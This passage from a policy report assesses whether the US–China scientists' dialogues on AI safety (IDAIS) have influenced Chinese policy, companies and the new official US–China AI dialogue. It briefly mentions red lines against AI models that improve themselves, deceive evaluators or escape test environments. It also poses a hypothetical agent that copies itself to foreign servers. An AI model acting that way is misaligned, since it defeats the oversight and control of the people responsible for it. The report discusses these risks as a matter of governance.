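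### Benefits and risks of the larger role

SAIF has its own researchers, so it can keep working on a question after the scientists' meetings end. The Beijing red line on self-improvement was two sentences long, and SAIF's workshop turned part of it into definitions and recommendations specific enough for a developer to dispute. The wider role probably also helps SAIF raise money, though the Packard Foundation did not cite SAIF's research or press coverage as a reason for its grants.

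SAIF has now published opinions on questions its guests are supposed to debate. A Chinese executive might object at a dialogue to telling the government about every dangerous internal test, then find a paper in which four of the organisers recommend prompt disclosure of catastrophic risks. He could reasonably wonder whether the draft statement was ever open to his view. An outside chair for the sessions would give him more reassurance, if SAIF does not already use one.

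The research could also attract political suspicion. In its advertisement for Yawen Duan's fellows, MATS lists native or bilingual Chinese and existing relationships with Chinese or Western AI researchers among the qualifications. These are sensible requirements for the work, but a hostile member of Congress or a Chinese security official could cite them as evidence that an American charity is building a network inside Chinese laboratories. The jointly written papers give such critics more to examine than a conference programme would, though they also let fair-minded readers see what the two sides have been working on together.

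## Have the dialogues changed what governments, companies or researchers do?

Ya-Qin Zhang has said that many governments, including China's, used the dialogues' results in forming policy, which is the strongest claim made for the dialogues' influence. As a founding convener, he may know of private briefings that outsiders do not, but he also has an interest in making the dialogues look useful. No government is known to have confirmed this.

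"Used" can also mean anything from an official reading the Beijing red lines before writing a speech to a ministry copying one into a regulation. Only the ministry would leave a public record of doing so. The organisers originally aimed to inform talks between governments, and a private conversation would be enough to do that. The lack of official confirmation therefore doesn't show that Zhang is wrong, but outsiders have to judge his claim by indirect evidence.

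The best such evidence would be an official text that cites the dialogues. The only known example is *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its references include the Ditchley and Beijing statements, the paper on US–China common ground by Siddiqui and colleagues, and the guide for organisers. Somebody at the agency evidently knew the dialogues' work well, but a reference in a survey of the field does not commit any government to anything. Policy documents often have no references, so similar wording is also worth looking for.

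### Borrowed wording in China's AI safety network

In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its origins and reprints part of a launch document in English and Chinese. Parts of the document closely resemble the statements from Beijing and Venice.

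| IDAIS statements, 2024 | CnAISDA launch document, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Venice: "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | The Chinese text has the same phrase, including "further"; the English text omits "further" |
| Venice: "set early-warning thresholds" | The English text has "set early warning thresholds"; the Chinese text asks for early warning but not for thresholds |
| Beijing: governments should have "levers" to stop people distributing or operating dangerous models | The Chinese text asks for the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models |

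"Red lines" and "early warning" are common terms, and either could have come from elsewhere, but three matches in one short document are harder to explain as coincidence. The launch event's hosts were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Andrew Yao, and the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan directs. Both men had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, which makes borrowing even more likely because their staff could easily have reused the text.

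This is the best documentary support for Zhang's claim, but it is only partial. According to Singer and colleagues, the network's leaders credibly say that they have the government's backing, though the exact relationship is unclear. They found no separate staff or budget for the network, which did not test models itself and had a website only in English. Its main job was to represent China in discussions abroad. The dialogues' wording had reached this body, but that does not show that it had reached the ministries that regulate Chinese companies.

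The document also leaves out the more demanding proposals. It encourages countries to invest more in safety research but doesn't mention devoting a third of research budgets to it, and it doesn't propose closing markets to countries with weak rules.

Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, trace the network's international origins to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes, rather than to the dialogues. They mention the Ditchley statement as one of several earlier signs of Chinese concern. In June 2024, Chinese panellists at a conference in Beijing responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. The following month, Communist Party leaders adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, and several institutions then competed for the role. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government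 probably backed the network mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions.

Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the 2023 guide for organisers with Fynn Heide. He was unlikely to overlook the dialogues' contribution, so their small role in the paper is evidence against claims that they had more influence.

Ideas also passed from participants' other work into the dialogues. In July 2024, a paper by several Chinese institutions, with Xue Lan as lead drafter, described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later, the Venice signatories used the same phrase in the title of their statement. In that case, the dialogue gave a wider audience to an idea its Chinese participants already held.

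### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese officials talked about keeping AI under human control before the first dialogue, at Ditchley, so the scientists there cannot have introduced them to the idea. An ethics document from the Ministry of Science and Technology called for human control in 2021, and Xue chaired the advisory body that published it. In July 2023, three months before the meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes his speech.

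The dialogues may have helped to change what Chinese officials meant by "controllable" AI. The Carnegie Endowment notes that party leaders had long used the word, but in contexts that suggested control by the Chinese state. A model that depended on American chips, for example, could be uncontrollable in this sense even if it always obeyed its user. The dialogues' participants were worried about a model that doesn't obey anyone.

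Chinese policy texts have since become much more specific about this second problem. A 2024 safety framework covered loss of control, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, though it was not a formal standard. Its third edition, published on 14 September 2026, lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The Beijing list of red lines also included self-improvement and deception.

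The resemblance is closer than it was in 2023, but it could have other sources. By 2026, researchers in several countries had published experiments in which models deceived people, and the framework's drafters could have read those. They could also have used the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which had similar red lines. People from the laboratory had signed statements from the dialogues, so the dialogues could have influenced the drafters indirectly, but nobody has shown that this happened.

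The framework is also only guidance, so a company that ignores the passage on self-improvement breaks no rule. Developers are meant to check safety during training, but Zhao notes that the framework gives no independent evaluator a legal right to watch them do it. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the line.

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 is the most prominent official text on the subject. MIRI quotes him as calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This sounds rather like the Venice statement, but even more like the official summary of a meeting of the party's Politburo in April 2025, which Singer and colleagues quote and which included technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. So the speech was probably based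 on the party's own earlier language. Experts such as Xue may have influenced the Politburo's wording, but any government planning for floods or epidemics would also want warning systems and emergency plans.

Specialists who discussed the speech for DigiChina disagreed about what lay behind it. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, pointed to an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal. It suggested a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought that Chinese leaders had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind, and took it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. Her explanation does not require the dialogues to have had any influence, but it is compatible with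 their having had some, because leaders who suddenly become interested in a problem will turn to the experts who already work on it.

### Participants who advise governments

The dialogues are most likely to influence Beijing through those experts. They include Xue, the State Council adviser; Fu Ying, the former vice-minister; and Zeng Yi, who sits on a national committee that helps to shape AI policy and was a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Officials in Beijing are more likely to listen to a warning that AI may escape human control if it comes from Yao than if it comes from Stuart Russell.

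He has said so in China, in stronger terms than the statements use. According to Singer and colleagues, he told the 2024 World AI Conference that if people do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". The newsletter Pekingnology reported that the party's newspaper, People's Daily, published an interview with Xue on the risks of AI about two weeks after Xi's speech.

But these people had access to officials before 2023, and several had already warned about AI. Showing that the dialogues mattered would require evidence that a participant told the government something different because of what they heard there, and such advice is normally private. The dialogues' influence on the international report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chairs is also hard to show. Zeng and Zhang both had advisory roles in the report, but the British government started it at Bletchley and would probably have recruited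 eminent Chinese scientists anyway.

Participants have certainly used the dialogues' vocabulary elsewhere. At a conference in Geneva in July 2025, Zhang called for research on "the red lines, the benchmarks, the thresholds, and the warning system", according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who signed the Shanghai statement two weeks later, then referred to Zhang's remark and asked for an international effort to define red lines. The same year, more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state signed a Call for AI Red Lines, which urged the United Nations to set binding limits. The Beijing statement was an early use of the term for AI, but the term was in general use by 2025, and Lu, who described the call for DigiChina, did not connect it with the dialogues.

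### What companies and laboratories did

Zhipu AI is the most suggestive case among companies. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Two months later, at an AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join a set of international safety commitments. Signatories promised to say which risks they considered intolerable and how they would manage them. 01.AI, whose founder Kai-Fu Lee had met the scientists in Beijing, joined in early 2025.

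MiniMax joined at the same time as 01.AI and had no known connection to the dialogues. A Chinese industry association also obtained similar promises from 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose employees signed none of the first four statements. Chinese companies evidently had other reasons to make such promises, such as government pressure or a wish to reassure foreign customers.

The promises have also had limited effects. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers after the 2025 World AI Conference, reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul or later had fulfilled the commitments. Compliance elsewhere was uneven too. DeepSeek did not join a second round of the Chinese promises. The Beijing meeting may have encouraged Zhipu to sign in Seoul, but the company had not yet done what it promised.

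Researchers have done more of what the signatories asked than governments or companies have, perhaps because they had less to give up. For example, SAIF held a workshop on self-improvement, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tested 18 models. Signatories were involved in both. The dialogues clearly influenced the workshop, but mostly because SAIF was continuing its own work. The tests are stronger evidence of influence, though the laboratory also drew on methods from other companies and institutes.

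### The new US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in May 2024, and later that year the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Official talks then stopped for two years. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the governments agreed in May 2026 to resume them. In September, at the White House, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

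The American agenda looks very much like that of the London dialogue. In May, a month after the London meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted talks aimed at keeping powerful models from non-state actors. In September, he mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The London signatories had written about cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors, and Siddiqui and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the American and Chinese governments discuss this threat.

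No public evidence connects Bessent's agenda to either text, and no serving American official is known to have signed any of the first four statements. American officials could see for themselves that models were getting better at hacking, and terrorists with new weapons are an obvious subject for two rivals who agree on little else. The scientists in London and the officials in Washington may have independently noticed the same danger and looked for subjects on which the two countries could easily agree.

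Other unofficial talks may also deserve credit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an edition of the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, notes that the number of Track II dialogues had grown. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. That series is a more likely influence on the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons than IDAIS, because the first two IDAIS statements dealt with AI that helps people build such weapons, not with AI that controls them.

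By 11 November 2026, the official US-China dialogue was still at an early stage. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by a Russian state news agency, quotes Bessent as saying that the United States had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and said they were still setting up the warning channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen around a summit on 18 and 19 November, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. It is unclear whether the officials had held their first full exchange by then.

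### Where three demands stand

The demand that **a third of research budgets go to safety** has made the least visible progress of the three. No government is known to require it, and the scientists have stopped pressing for it. Neither the final Venice text nor the London statement contains a figure, and in Geneva Zhang asked for continued investment in safety research without saying how much. No comparable public figures exist for what the leading developers spend on safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have moved towards a third since 2023.

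China comes closest to requiring the registration of powerful models. Tse told the Geneva audience that companies there must register generative AI with the government and go through safety and security assessments before releasing it to the public. Zhang said he had argued for three years that models and AI agents should be registered, was glad to see some of this in China, and hoped it would spread. The Digital Watch transcript attributes his remarks to the next speaker.

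The Chinese system differs from what he signed at Ditchley. Zhao explains that the duty to register depends mainly on whether a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. The Ditchley proposal would require a company to register a model capable of designing dangerous viruses, even if the company used it only in its own laboratory. The Chinese rule might not apply to that model because the public can't use it, but it may apply to a harmless public chatbot that writes poems. China also adopted its generative AI rules in July 2023, before the first dialogue, so they are not evidence of the dialogues' influence.

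American policy moved away from the scientists' position for a time after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In September 2026, Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies while they train their models. Outsiders would learn more from this than from a register, but Zhao stresses that it was a proposal, not American law.

**Emergency agreements.** This demand has progressed further than the other two. The US–China warning channel comes closest to what the Venice signatories wanted, but it covers only one part of their plan, the exchange of warnings between countries.

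Suppose an American company discovers that its agent has copied itself to servers in Guangzhou. With a working channel, Washington can warn Beijing within hours, but only if the company tells Washington, which the published plans for the channel don't require. The two governments then still have to decide who shuts down which servers. The Venice plan would have required the company to report the incident and would have settled some of the response beforehand. It would also have included other countries, whereas a channel between Washington and Beijing is of little use if the agent is in Singapore.

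### The comparison with Pugwash

The dialogues' supporters often cite the Pugwash conferences as an example of how private scientists can affect policy. In 1955, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons, and a small group did so in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Noema credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

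This list is generous. Its author co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice dialogue, and the 2023 guide for organisers names only the test ban and the missile treaty. Governments negotiated each treaty for their own reasons, and scholars can disagree about how much the scientists contributed.

Pugwash was useful because its participants could speak to officials on both sides, met often enough to trust each other, and worked on technical questions that negotiators needed to answer. IDAIS also brings the same people together often enough to build trust, and six people signed all of its first four statements. It has begun on the technical questions too, as the Venice signatories asked for research into ways of checking a rival's claims. The published results so far are mostly definitions and lists of methods. None of the statements contains a finished inspection scheme that an official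 could use to negotiate limits on training runs.

The comparison is weakest on access to officials, and the problem is in Washington rather than Beijing. The Chinese group has well-placed advisers, while the Americans are mostly professors, with a few people from companies and non-profits. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". An administration with that view was unlikely to ask Russell or Tegmark what they had learned in Venice. By the autumn of 2026 it had become more interested in AI incidents, but there is no sign that it consulted them then either.

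IDAIS also has to deal with companies, which Pugwash largely did not. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so an agreement between governments could limit the weapons directly. But private developers train most frontier models, so even a scientist with excellent access to the White House would have to rely on it to persuade or compel several competing companies.

Pugwash also took time. The test ban came in 1963, six years after the first conference, and the missile treaty in 1972. In 1960, three years after that conference, none of the treaties on Noema's list existed, so Pugwash's record then looked much like IDAIS's in 2026. But many dialogues that never achieved anything also looked like this after three years, and AI is changing so fast that six years may be too long to wait.

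### Do statements by the already convinced matter?

A critic could say that the dialogues only produce agreement among people who already agreed and have no power to act on it. Some Chinese experts are impatient too. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (September 2025), Dong complained that the world's experts had identified shared risks at "conference after conference" and that their apparent agreement hid a deeper problem. She was writing for the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads, so she was familiar with such talks. Xue told an American panel on 29 April 2026, ten days after the London meeting, that international efforts on AI were "not enough and not very effective", according to Tsinghua I-AIIG, the institute he directs.

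Governments may also have different priorities from other groups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the consultations before one intergovernmental meeting in 2026, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups put safety first, but governments alone put capacity-building first, which mainly means helping countries to develop and use AI. A sixth statement from the dialogues about catastrophe might not change governments' priorities.

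But not everyone already agreed. Zhang Peng and ByteDance's Li Hang had shown little public concern about frontier AI before they signed in Beijing. Fu Ying and Bengio both took part in the Venice dialogue, yet five months later she publicly disputed his warnings about open-source models. She accepted that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. The disagreement matters because China's leading developers release many of their models openly. It also shows that two people can sign the same statement about red lines and still disagree about whether a company should publish a model.

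The best defence of the dialogues is that they can make it easier for officials to raise concerns before negotiations start. IAPS argues that a published summary can create common knowledge, so that people in both countries know that experts on the other side are worried and that this is public. Suppose an American and a Chinese official each fear that a model could copy itself, but neither wants to bring it up because the other might suspect a trick to slow his country down. If well-known scientists from both countries have already signed a text about the risk, either official can mention the text rather than his own fear.

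Shared terms help for the same reason, and the official dialogue still lacks some, including an agreed name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls it the China–US AI Dialogue. If negotiators cannot settle on a name, they will probably need help to agree on what counts as a serious incident. The scientists have worked on several of the relevant definitions since 2024, though their English and Chinese texts do not always match either.

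Personal contact between experts may matter most when their governments aren't talking. Chinese and Western experts met at the Venice, Shanghai and London dialogues during the two years when the two governments held no formal talks on AI. When the talks resumed, some of the people Beijing was likely to consult already knew their foreign counterparts well. Those relationships are useful only if someone draws on them, and neither government has said which outside experts, if any, are helping it to prepare.
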